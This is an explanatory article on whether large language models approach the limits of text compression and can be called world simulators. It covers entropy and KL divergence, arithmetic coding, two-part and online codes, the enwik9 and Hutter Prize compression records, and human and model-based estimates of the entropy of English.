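# Do large language models approach the limit of compression, and are they world simulators?

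## The two claims and the ideas they rest on

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, the model's weights, until it gives high probability to the words that actually came next across a large collection of text. A file compressor can use the same probabilities, because text that the model predicts well takes few bits to store. Claude Shannon connected prediction to compression in the 1948 paper that founded information theory, and two ambitious claims about today's models build on that connection.

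The compression claim is that as language models get bigger and train on more text, they approach the best compression of their data that any method could achieve. The simulator claim adds that a predictor that good must contain a model of the world the text describes, and should therefore be called a "world simulator".

The compression claim in its current form comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes the many techniques of modern AI as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, "training a compressor" (or, equivalently, a predictor) on a very large body of data. Davidmanheim (2026), in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him making a stronger claim, that "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression". *Evaluating Large Language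 Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) traces the idea back to several researchers in 2023, including Ilya Sutskever, who used compression to explain why training on unlabelled data works.

Pachocki does not say that models are near the limit. OpenAI's own loss figures accompany the argument, but *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists an "unknown floor" among the difficulties that Pachocki concedes. Two other papers make bolder claims. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) argues that training a language model is mathematically equivalent to approximating an ideal predictor that no computer can run. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports that training brings models close to a different limit, an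 optimal compression inside the network.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported the simulator claim in Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He raised the question of whether text models can have "a real conception of how the world operates" and called it definitively answered. His answer was that text models will "go to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which is a forecast about ability and does not establish what is inside the network. The usual argument linking compression to simulation appears in Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a software vendor's summary of remarks by the team behind that model. The argument is that whatever predicts unseen data well has discovered structure, a "compressed internal representation of the world".

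A world model is an internal representation of a domain's states and how they change. A world simulator is a system that someone can run forward to produce what would happen in the domain. A network might have a world model without being a world simulator, because its output could still become nonsensical after fifty steps.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually appear in a text gives its probability for the whole text.

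The number of bits needed to encode a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. A sender and a receiver who hold the same model can compute the same probabilities before every token, so the sender only needs to transmit enough bits to identify the actual token. Arithmetic coding brings the total for a long text to within a couple of bits of the theoretical sum, as Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*, and the receiver recovers the text exactly. A compressor can also be turned into a model. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) built a generative model from an ordinary compressor such as gzip.

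Loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average number of bits needed to encode each token of a text using the model's predictions. Training on next-token prediction lowers the loss directly, so calling a language model a compressor only describes how developers train it. The controversy is over how good a compressor it becomes and what follows from that.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. It is the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict, so a loss of 3 bits per token is a perplexity of 2³, or 8. Papers often use natural logarithms and give the loss in nats, each about 1.44 bits, but the perplexity is the same. Loss per token also depends on how the text is split into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their per-token perplexity even if they predict the text no better.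 Dividing the total loss in bits by the size of the text in bytes gives bits per byte, which can be compared across tokenizers.

These measures suit a base model, which is a model that has had only next-token training. Post-training is later training, such as reinforcement learning, that shapes how a base model behaves. An important case is the training of reasoning models, which Pachocki, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), describes as unlocking pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. Post-training pushes a model's probabilities toward useful answers and away from the statistics of ordinary text, so its loss on ordinary text can get worse while the model becomes more useful. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) accordingly objects that perplexity misses "at least half the picture" of progress.

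### A source with four symbols

Suppose a machine prints one letter at a time, each independent of the last. It prints A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. A good code gives common letters shorter strings of bits, say 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. The average length is then ½×1 + ¼×2 + ⅛×3 + ⅛×3 = 1.75 bits per letter. This is the entropy of the source, H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), where P(x) is the true probability of letter x. No code that lets a reader recover the letters has a lower average length.

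Now take two predictors with the wrong probabilities. One assigns 1/4 to each of the four letters. The other reverses the order, assigning 1/2 to D, 1/4 to C, and 1/8 each to A and B.

| | True probability | Bits with the true probabilities | Bits with equal probabilities | Bits with reversed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
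| D | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss (average bits) | | 1.75 | 2 | 2.625 |
| Extra bits per letter | | 0 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Perplexity | | 3.4 | 4 | 6.2 |

A thousand letters take about 1,750 bits with the true probabilities, 2,000 with equal ones and 2,625 with the reversed ones. The last predictor has a perplexity of 6.2 even though the source has only four letters, so being confidently wrong gives a higher loss than treating every letter as equally likely. A predictor that gives zero probability to something that occurs has an infinite loss. Larsen and colleagues use this to show how a developer could game a limit on perplexity. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but might still be extremely capable.

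The extra bits have a name, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a formula, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)), where Q holds the predictor's probabilities. It follows that

loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

The identity is exact, and it follows from writing −log Q(x) as −log P(x) + log (P(x)/Q(x)) and averaging over the source. It splits the loss into two parts. The floor, or irreducible loss, comes from the source, and no amount of training can reduce it. The gap, or reducible loss, is the divergence, which comes from the predictor's errors. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the predictor's probabilities match the source's. The gap therefore measures how close a predictor is to the limit, as the number of extra bits per symbol needed to store the text with that predictor instead of a perfect one.

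In real text, unlike the four-letter machine's output, each symbol depends on earlier ones. Imagine a second machine that prints ABACABAD over and over. Half its letters are still A, a quarter B, and an eighth each C and D, so a predictor that uses only these frequencies still has a loss of 1.75 bits. Looking back three letters cuts the loss to 0.25 bits, because the only uncertainty left is whether C or D follows ABA. Looking back four letters cuts it to zero. When symbols depend on earlier ones, the lowest achievable average loss is the entropy rate, which is the average unpredictability per symbol given all the earlier text. With less context, the lowest achievable loss is higher. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines irreducible error in this way, as uncertainty due to information missing from the input, which would persist even with a perfect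 model. A larger model therefore can't reduce this error, although more context can.

We can't calculate the entropy of English directly, because nobody knows its true probabilities as we do for the four-letter machine. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates entropy by fitting curves to models' losses. It found that loss falls with scale towards a constant, and that the remainder shrinks as a power of model size or computing power. The paper interprets the constant as the entropy of the data and the remainder as the KL divergence. This interpretation assumes, as the identity itself does not, that an infinitely large network with unlimited data would match the source exactly. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the fitted constant is roughly 600 nats per image, and models with a billion parameters came within a few nats of it.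 The paper could not extract a meaningful constant for language.

A later paper, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), estimates the limit by extrapolating from the losses of publicly released models. Its working floor is 0.593 bits per byte, with 512 bytes of context. The best base model in its comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached 0.682. These losses differ by 7%, but their gaps to the floor (0.044 and 0.089) differ by a factor of two. Claims about how close a model is to the limit therefore depend heavily on the extrapolated floor. If the true floor were 0.55, the gaps would be 0.088 and 0.132, which differ by a factor of 1.5.

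### The training file and new text

"The best possible compression of their data" can mean either storing the training file in as few bits as possible or predicting new text from the same source as well as possible.

The identity applies to text that wasn't used to set the model's weights. A model can score below the entropy on its own training text by memorising it. For example, a predictor that stored one run of a thousand letters from the random four-letter machine could reproduce that run at zero bits per letter, well under the entropy of 1.75, but storing the run would not help it predict letter 1,001.

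A fair count of a given file's compressed size includes the decoder, which could otherwise simply contain the file. Greene compressed a megabyte of 2026 news articles with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model released about a year before they appeared. The result was 0.80 bits per byte, against 3.03 for gzip, but including the model's weights raises it to 4,801. The 0.80 figure is the model's loss on new text, which is relevant to how close it comes to the limit of compression, while 4,801 is the rate for sending that one megabyte to someone who has no model. For a training file, sender and receiver can use fewer bits by training identical models in step as the data arrives. The total is then the sum of the losses along the way, and nobody transmits the weights.

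### Three limits that share a name

Writers who say that language models approach optimal compression may have any of these in mind:

- The entropy rate of a source is the lowest average loss that any predictor of new text from that source can reach.
- The code length of the universal predictor is the number of bits a given text costs under Ray Solomonoff's ideal method, which weighs every program that could have produced the text by its length and which no computer can carry out.
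- The optimal trade-off inside a network is the most information about the coming text that its internal representations can hold for a given amount of information about the text so far.

The ABACABAD machine shows how they differ. Its entropy rate is zero. The universal predictor starts with no knowledge of the source and has to find the pattern, so its total loss on the first thousand letters is above zero, though no more than the length of the shortest program that prints the pattern forever. (For a single finite string, the length of the shortest program that outputs it is the string's Kolmogorov complexity.) A network that discards everything it reads is at one end of the optimal trade-off curve, because it holds no information about the past or the future. Its predictions are no better than the letter frequencies alone allow.

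That last case matters for reading Conklin and colleagues, who measure how close a network's representations come to the trade-off curve, known as the Information Bottleneck bound. In OLMo2 7B, the model they followed through training, the representations began to approach the bound as the loss levelled off, but the definition doesn't require the two to happen together. They distinguish their subject, the lossy way a network keeps some information and drops the rest, from the lossless coding of files.

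The universal predictor has drawn the sharpest disagreement. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) contradicts Wan and Mei. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the condition on which the dispute depends. If training sequences come from many sources, each with some prior weight, then minimising the loss yields a weighted mixture of those sources. The mixture is Solomonoff's predictor only in the idealised case where the weights are universal, covering everything a program could generate and favouring short programs. The internet is one such mixture, heavy on news, code and conversation. A model could reach the floor on internet text and still predict badly on simple sequences that people rarely write down.

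### The order of judgement

Measurement has to come first, because a loss measured in one company's tokens can't be compared with another company's loss, let alone with a limit. The next step is to estimate the limit, since without an estimate a falling loss shows progress but not how much further it could fall. Only then is it worth comparing a model with the universal predictor, and that comparison requires data from outside the usual mixture of human text. The simulator claim needs a definition before it needs evidence, because "contains some information about the world" and "can stand in for the world when run forward" call for very different experiments. Testing comes last, and it has to examine more than the loss. For example, a table of what follows each run of four letters and a counter that steps through the eight positions of the cycle both predict the ABACABAD machine perfectly,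 so their losses are identical, even though only the counter represents where the machine is in its cycle.

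## Measuring how well a model compresses text

Nobody has to build a compressor to find out how small a language model could make a text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose text that the model did not see in training, and count its bytes.
2. Run the model over the text and record the probability it gave, at each position, to the token that actually came next.
3. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of each probability and add up the results, which gives the compressed size in bits.
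4. Divide by the number of bytes.

Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so a model that scores 0.8 bits per byte would shrink a text to a tenth of its size. Some papers report that fraction as a percentage called the compression rate, which here would be 10%.

### Arithmetic coding on a three-token string

The sum in step 3 corresponds to a real file size because of arithmetic coding. For example, the text "The cat sat" might be split into three tokens, to which a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The sender and receiver both start with the interval from 0 to 1. Before each token, they divide the current interval into slices, one for every token in the vocabulary, in an agreed order. Each slice's share of the interval equals the model's probability for its token. The sender keeps the slice for the token that comes next, and the process repeats inside that slice.

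| Token | Probability | Slice, as a share of the current interval | Interval that remains | Bits (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.00 |
| cat | 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 2.32 |
| sat | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.33 to 0.37 | 1.32 |

The last interval is 0.04 wide, which is the product of the three probabilities, and −log₂ 0.04 is 4.64 bits, the sum of the last column. The sender now needs a binary fraction inside that interval. Each binary digit halves the range, so 0 means 0 to 0.5, 01 means 0.25 to 0.5, and 010 means 0.25 to 0.375. The shortest string whose whole range fits between 0.33 and 0.37 is 010110, which covers 0.34375 to 0.359375. Six bits therefore encode a text that takes 88 bits as plain characters.

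The receiver reads 010110 as the number 0.34375, which lies in the slice for "The". With "The" decoded, the receiver's copy of the model supplies the probabilities for the second token, and the number turns out to lie in the slice for "cat", then in the slice for "sat". (The sender also has to transmit the length of the text or mark its end.)

Six bits is more than 4.64, but the coder rounds once per file, not once per token, so researchers usually skip the coder and report the sum.

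Anyone who does run the coder needs the two copies of the model to agree exactly, since a small rounding difference can move the edge of a slice and garble the rest of the file. Builders of real compressors take precautions against this. For example, *cmix-obias*, a 2026 entry for a compression contest described below, stops with an error on a computer with the wrong version of a system library, because continuing would produce the wrong text.

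### Choices that change the result

The tokenizer still affects a score measured in bits per byte. The same text can often be split into several different token sequences, and the model gives some probability to each, but the procedure counts only the sequence that the tokenizer produces. The tokenizer also affects how well the network learns. Delétang and colleagues trained small Transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on Wikipedia text. A model with 200,000 parameters compressed text to 19.3% of its original size with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, and to 22.9% with single characters. A model with 38 million parameters did better with single characters, reaching 6.4% rather than 9.0%. A difference in bits per byte between two models may therefore come partly or entirely from their tokenizers.

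Context length matters because a predictor has the least information at the start of a passage. Delétang and colleagues cut a billion bytes of Wikipedia into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each piece separately. Gzip's rate rose from 32.3% on the whole file to 48.1% on the pieces, and the rate of LZMA2, the stronger method used in 7-Zip, rose from 23.0% to 50.0%. Language models also compress text less well when it is cut up. An evaluator can slide the window along so that nearly every token has a full context behind it, but that takes far more computing time than cutting the text into separate blocks. A developer who slides the window will report a lower loss than one who cuts the text, even if their models are identical.

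The kind of text affects the score even more. Greene ran the Qwen3 models on 2026 news, a papal encyclical from May 2026 and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, a novel in a largely invented language. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.60 bits per byte on the news, 0.56 on the encyclical and 1.87 on the novel. Gzip also needs more bits for the novel than for the news, but only about a fifth more (3.68 against 3.03), whereas the language model needs about three times as many. Going from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters cut the news score by 25% but the novel's score by only 11%, so a rate of progress measured on one kind of text can't be assumed to hold for another.

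Formatting can affect a model's measured perplexity more than anything else does. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) assembled a benchmark of 546 kinds of English text and code, and found that the same model could have a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlapped with it. This difference of about 15 bits per token presumably comes from how the compilers cleaned the two collections, since a model that predicts academic prose well in one should also do so in the other. *Paloma* also found that the most frequent strings account for most of the measured loss. A model could therefore get much better at predicting the rare words that carry a text's content while its average loss hardly changed.

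Overlap with the training data is the most serious of these problems because it always lowers the loss. One defence is to test on text newer than the model, as Greene did with the news and the encyclical. Another is to remove the test text from the training data. Magnusson and colleagues discarded every training document containing a paragraph that exactly matched one in their test text. They ignored very short paragraphs, which match by accident, and code, because its lines repeat so often. Both defences can miss some overlap, since a new article may quote an old one at length, and exact matching won't catch a paraphrase or a copy with different punctuation.

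### How much a model can store

Whether overlap is a serious worry depends on how much text the weights can hold. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) measured this by training Transformers on random strings. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can encode them in fewer bits only by memorizing them. A token drawn at random from 2,048 options takes 11 bits to encode with a model that hasn't seen it. If the trained model gives that token a probability of 1/2, it takes only 1 bit, so the weights must hold 10 bits of information about it. The total savings across the training set stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much more random data the model received. With ordinary text, the models memorized particular examples until they reached this capacity. Beyond that point, they memorized less about each example and got better at predicting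 text they had not seen.

If the figure holds for models much larger than the ones they trained, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters, a model with 70 billion parameters could store about 31 gigabytes. The best compressors reduce a billion bytes of Wikipedia to about a tenth of a gigabyte, so the model could hold about three hundred files of that size, and its limited capacity doesn't rule out that it has stored any particular test document. But five terabytes of training text, compressed equally well, would take about 500 gigabytes, of which the model could hold only about 6%. Most of the reduction in average loss on a corpus of that size must therefore come from regularities that many documents share.

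These are amounts of information, and they don't translate directly into pages a model can recite word for word. A model can store half the bits of a passage and still be unable to reproduce it.

### Counting the model: the two-part code

A stricter way to deal with memorisation is to charge for it. A two-part code adds the size of the decoder, weights included, to the size of the compressed text:

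total = bits for the weights and program + Σ −log₂ p(token).

Counting the model's weights adds a fixed amount to the compressed size, so it matters less as the text grows. Greene extrapolates that Qwen3-0.6B, with 600 megabytes of weights, would overtake zstd, a modern general-purpose compressor, after about 2.88 gigabytes of news. Larger models need much more text. The 14-billion-parameter version saves another 0.2 bits per byte but adds 13.4 gigabytes of weights, so it would overtake the 0.6B model only after about 530 gigabytes.

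The best-known figures of this kind come from a 2023 paper by Delétang and colleagues, who used Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress images and speech. They cut photographs from ImageNet into small greyscale patches and audiobooks from LibriSpeech into short snippets, then converted the bytes into text characters that the model could read. According to the abstract, Chinchilla compressed the patches to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reached 30.3%. The paper's results table lists 48.0% and 21.0% for Chinchilla, which are worse than the abstract's figures but still better than PNG and FLAC.

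Chinchilla's training data consisted of web text, books and code. Delétang and colleagues attribute its ability to compress images to in-context learning, in which the model learns a picture's statistics from the earlier pixels without any change to its weights. Their small Transformers, trained only on Wikipedia, could not do this, and the one with 3.2 million parameters more than doubled the size of the images.

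"Language Modeling Is Compression" also reports rates that include the model's weights in the compressed size, at two bytes per parameter. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes and each dataset was one gigabyte, so its rates rose to roughly 14,000% on all three kinds of data. On Wikipedia, the 3.2-million-parameter Transformer now had the best rate, 17.7%, compared with 23.0% for LZMA2. The best model size depends on the amount of data, and beyond that size, additional parameters add more bits to the total than they save by compressing the data better. Tsai (2026) has since reduced the rate for existing language models on the same Wikipedia file to about 18%, weights included, without training them any further.

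A model's loss on new text, without adding the model's size, is still the figure to compare with the lowest average loss possible on a source. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a file, so the relevant total for it includes the model's size. A file's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the combined size of the archive and decoder from any working compressor.

### Learning while compressing: the online code

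The two-part code includes the weights in the message, even though the receiver could compute them. The training program, the random seed and the training text together determine a trained network's weights. A receiver who has the program and the seed, and has already decoded the first part of the text, can therefore train on that part and get the same weights as the sender.

The online code, also known as prequential coding, makes use of this. Sender and receiver start from identical random weights. The sender encodes a first batch of text with the untrained model, which is expensive. Both sides then train on that batch in exactly the same way, and the sender encodes the next batch with the slightly better model. Greene gives the total as

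total = Σ −log₂ p(token, under the weights before that step) + the size of the program.

The sum does not include the number of parameters. If you plot the loss in bits per token against the number of tokens, the sum is the area under the training curve. Developers usually quote only the final loss, which is the height of the curve at its right-hand end. Suppose one model averages 1.5 bits per byte over the first tenth of the text, another averages 3, and both then settle at 0.8. Over the whole text they average 0.87 and 1.02 bits per byte, so the faster learner is the better compressor.

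Memorising doesn't help here unless the text repeats itself, because the sender encodes each token before the sender's or receiver's model has trained on it. Decompressing the file takes a lot of computing time, because the receiver has to repeat the entire training run.

Results from nncp, an online neural compressor by the programmer Fabrice Bellard, show this effect. Its latest version uses 1.19 bits per byte for the first 100 million bytes of a Wikipedia file and 0.85 for the full billion bytes, a fall of 28%. Part of this fall occurs because the later articles are easier to compress. Gzip's bits per byte also fall by 11% between the same two files, even though it uses at most the previous 32 kilobytes as context. The rest of nncp's fall is plausibly due to the model improving as it processes more text.

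### tufazip and the Wikipedia records

That file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as of 3 March 2006, including markup. Matt Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the combined size of the compressed file and a zip archive of the decompressor, smallest first. It sets no limit on time or hardware and offers no prize.

In September 2026, a program called tufazip took second place. Its developer, Tommy He (2026), reports a total of 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.843 bits per byte, including the decoder and all the weights the receiver needs at the start. The program combines the two codes. Before compression begins, He trains a model with 34 million parameters and compresses it to 4.33 megabytes, about one bit per parameter. This is the two-part code, and it makes up 4% of the total. The program then copies two trained layers of this model into the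 twelve layers of a larger Transformer with 163 million parameters. After that, each layer learns separately as the program processes the file. The decoder repeats this learning, so the archive doesn't need to include the finished network, which at two bytes per parameter would take 326 megabytes, three times the size of the entire archive.

Every byte of the starting model counts against the score, so including the model helps only if it saves more bytes than it adds. He compared designs on the first 100 million bytes of the file, then ran the promising ones on the whole file.

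Below, tufazip stands beside programs from Mahoney's table of March 2026. The times come from different machines, so they are only a rough guide.

| Program | Method of prediction | Total bytes | Bits per byte | Time to decompress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tufazip | Transformer | 105,388,353 | 0.843 | about a week |
| nncp v3.2 | Transformer | 107,261,318 | 0.858 | 2.8 days |
| cmix v21 | blend of many small models | 108,244,767 | 0.866 | 7.4 days |
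| fx2-cmix | lighter relative of cmix | 110,351,665 | 0.883 | 3.1 days |
| jax-compress | LSTM, an older type of neural network | 113,393,442 | 0.907 | 1.3 days |
| xz | repeated strings | 197,368,568 | 1.579 | 20 seconds |
| gzip | repeated strings | 322,630,796 | 2.581 | 17 seconds |

No program in the March table compresses the file to a smaller size than tufazip, so at least one better program must have entered before September. By late November there were more. Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer*, writes that a dozen hybrid compressors can beat the transformer's score, though none of them relies on a neural network alone. Downing also reports that compressing the file takes about a week on two Nvidia B200s, which are among the most powerful AI chips, and that restoring it takes equally long.

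The best results on enwik9 are improving slowly. In 2021, *NNCP v2* described the first practical Transformer to beat the best text compressors on that benchmark, and the program's total was 114.3 million bytes. By October 2023 the program's total had fallen to 107.3 million, and tufazip improves on that by less than 2%.

Chinchilla 70B scored 0.66 on the same file, not counting its weights and with only 2,048 bytes of context at a time, so 0.84 should not be taken as near the limit for Wikipedia text. Some of that advantage may come from memorization, because Wikipedia was in its training data. But a compressor that has to learn English, markup and general knowledge from a single gigabyte starts at a large disadvantage, and its total includes the extra bits it uses while learning.

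However, a pretrained model does not guarantee a better score. *ts_zip*, which uses a language model with 169 million parameters trained mostly on English, compresses enwik9 to 135,443,237 bytes, or 1.084 bits per byte, without counting the weights. tufazip uses a network of almost the same size, and its result is 22% smaller even with everything counted. The programs differ in other ways too, but for models this small, adapting to the file seems to matter more than pretraining on English.

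### The Hutter Prize and what its rules exclude

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter sponsors a cash contest on the same file. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the contest has paid out €29,945 of its €500,000 so far. The latest record it lists, dated September 2024, is 110,793,128 bytes by the prize's own accounting, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's fx2-cmix. A new winner must beat that by at least 1%, with a total below 109,685,197 bytes.

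Tufazip would qualify on size alone, at more than four million bytes below the threshold. But entries may use no more than 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours of running time on roughly one processor core. Under those limits, trained weights are very small, and the offline-trained network in *cmix-obias* takes up only 23,002 bytes.

Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries are overfitted to enwik9, and asks whether they learn syntax, meaning or merely formatting. Mahoney's description of starlit, the 2021 winner, gives grounds for suspecting overfitting. Starlit first rearranges the articles so that similar ones are next to each other, and stores a list of the new order inside the program. The decoder restores the original order by sorting the titles alphabetically. The record is still valid because the list counts toward the total size, but the same program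 might lose much of its lead on a different gigabyte of text.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* accepts that counting a model's size as part of the compressed size prevents cheating, but argues that it also excludes the methods that have driven AI forward. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte must compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size, and the contest offers one gigabyte. The essay proposes dropping the size penalty and testing systems on future edits to Wikipedia, which they can't have memorised, with a fixed limit on computing power. Entrants would also receive the current champion's predictions and score only for the bits they save beyond them.

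OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest caps the model's size instead of adding it to the score. According to CodeSOTA's *OpenAI Parameter Golf*, the whole submission must fit in 16 million bytes, training may take no more than ten minutes, and the score is bits per byte on web text kept out of training. Entrants have lowered the score from 1.2244 to 1.0565. These scores aren't comparable to tufazip's 0.843, because the text is different and weights within the cap don't add to the score. Within the contest, the text and limits are the same for everyone, so a lower score does mean a better predictor for its size.

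## Estimating the lowest possible loss

The lowest loss anyone has measured on a source is an upper limit on that source's floor, because no predictor's average loss on new text can be below the floor. A lower limit can't be measured in the same way, because someone might always build a better predictor. Researchers have instead tried to estimate the floor by studying how well people guess text, how loss falls with more context, and how it falls as models and training sets grow.

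### People as predictors

Claude Shannon made the first serious estimates for English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He used an alphabet of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. If all 27 were equally likely, each would take log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits to encode. Accounting for how common each symbol is reduces this to 4.03 bits. Accounting for the previous symbol as well reduces it to 3.32, and accounting for the previous two reduces it to 3.1. Counting how often longer sequences occur soon becomes impractical, because there are more than 14 million possible sequences of five symbols.

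Shannon instead used people, since anyone fluent in English implicitly knows a great deal about its statistics. His subject read the start of a passage and then guessed each following letter in turn, trying until the guess was right, while Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject needed one guess for 79 symbols, two for 8, and more than five for another 8.

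The list of guess counts contains as much information as the text. An exact copy of the subject would make the same guesses in the same order, and could recover the text from the counts alone. But the counts don't determine the entropy exactly. Suppose a subject needs one guess for 80% of letters, two for 10% and three for 10%. Two very different texts could produce that record:

- Every letter has a favourite with probability 0.8 and two alternatives with probability 0.1 each. The entropy is 0.92 bits per letter.
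- 70% of letters are certain, and the other 30% are a toss-up among three equally likely options. The entropy is 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits per letter.

Shannon's upper and lower bounds correspond to these two extremes. With 100 letters of context, they were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter. The lower bound holds only if the subject always guesses letters in order from most to least likely. A subject who sometimes tries a less likely letter first will produce a lower bound that is too high, so the true value could be below 0.6.

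Thomas Cover and Roger King removed the ambiguity in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978) by asking people to bet. Before each letter, a subject divides their play money among the 27 symbols, and the money on the correct symbol pays back 27 times the stake. The bets reveal the subject's probabilities and not just their order. If a subject starts with 1 unit of money and has S after n letters, then

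loss = log₂ 27 − (log₂ S)/n.

Someone who spreads the money evenly across the possible next letters never gains or loses, and scores 4.75 bits per letter. Twelve subjects bet on 75 letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and their bets gave an estimate of 1.34 bits per letter. At that rate, one dollar grows to about 10⁷⁷ dollars by the end of the passage.

The gambling estimate, like a language model's loss, is only an upper limit on the lowest possible loss. Language models have since gone well below it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* reports a loss equivalent to 0.48 bits per byte for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on web pages from August 2026, where the model also had to predict capitals, digits and punctuation. Web pages and a biography may differ in difficulty, but the gap is so wide that 1.3 bits is probably far above the lowest possible loss for English in general.

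### How loss falls with context

A language model can assign probabilities to thousands of letters in a row, which no person can do carefully. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) ran four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters over long documents and averaged the loss at each position. A character at position 5,000 has about 5,000 characters of context, so comparing the loss across positions shows how much additional context helps.

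With 100 characters of context, the losses fall within Shannon's bounds. Scheibner and colleagues found that the entropy keeps falling with longer contexts, whereas Shannon thought it levelled off at about 100 characters. On C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, the loss was still declining slowly at about 10,000 characters, where their measurements stop. On Wikipedia, the loss also declined well past 1,000 characters. Poetry was harder to predict than either, and its loss seemed to level off.

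As the context grows, a larger share of tokens becomes almost certain, and the remaining tokens become slightly easier to predict. These two changes contribute about equally to the decline. We would expect more almost-certain tokens if long documents often repeat earlier names, phrases and formatting. During training, the loss settled quickly at short contexts but took much longer to improve at long ones.

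Scheibner and colleagues also measured, without using a model, how many bits knowing one character saves in predicting another some distance away. In C4, a small dependence remains at distances of thousands of characters, so the long-range structure is not just an artefact of the models. A shared topic could explain this dependence without distant characters influencing each other directly. For example, a page about chemistry may have more digits throughout. But if the topic were all that mattered, the loss should level off once a reader had worked out what the page was about.

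One weakness of the experiment is that the characters with the most context also come late in their documents. If the later parts of web pages are easier to predict, the loss would fall with position even for a model that ignored distant text. Long Wikipedia articles were cut into several strings, so some late passages were scored with little context. This makes that explanation less likely for Wikipedia but doesn't rule it out.

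In *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, De Giuli (2026) tried to work out the limit these curves approach. The theory treats each document as using its own version of a shared grammar, with some rules switched on and others off. When a rule first appears, the reader learns that it is on. New rules appear less and less often as the document goes on, so each extra stretch of context helps less than the last. The gap between the loss and its final limit then shrinks roughly as a power of the context length.

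| Model | Text | Fitted limit (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | C4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | C4 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 8B | C4 | 0.84 |
| Scheibner and colleagues' own 1.7B model | C4 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Wikipedia | 0.69 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Poetry | 1.20 |

The four C4 limits should be the same if they measure a property of C4. OLMo, Llama and Qwen had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters, yet their fitted limits range from 0.72 to 0.84. The fourth model had the worst losses at long contexts but has the lowest fitted limit. De Giuli traced the curves from published graphs and adjusted some of the fits, both by hand, which explains part of the spread. The limits for Llama and Qwen are also probably too high, because the two models' losses were still falling at the longest contexts, where the fitted curves had nearly flattened.

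### Hilberg's conjecture

In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reexamined Shannon's results and argued that the entropy of the next character kept falling, without a plateau, in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of characters already known. If that continued forever, the entropy rate of English would be zero.

Long texts can contain information even if the entropy rate is zero. If the next character has an entropy of 13/√N bits, which matches Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits at N = 100, then the first N characters contain about 26√N bits in total, which keeps growing, but ever more slowly. A novel of a million characters would contain about 26,000 bits, or 3.25 kilobytes, which seems far too small because it is about the size of a page or two of plain text.

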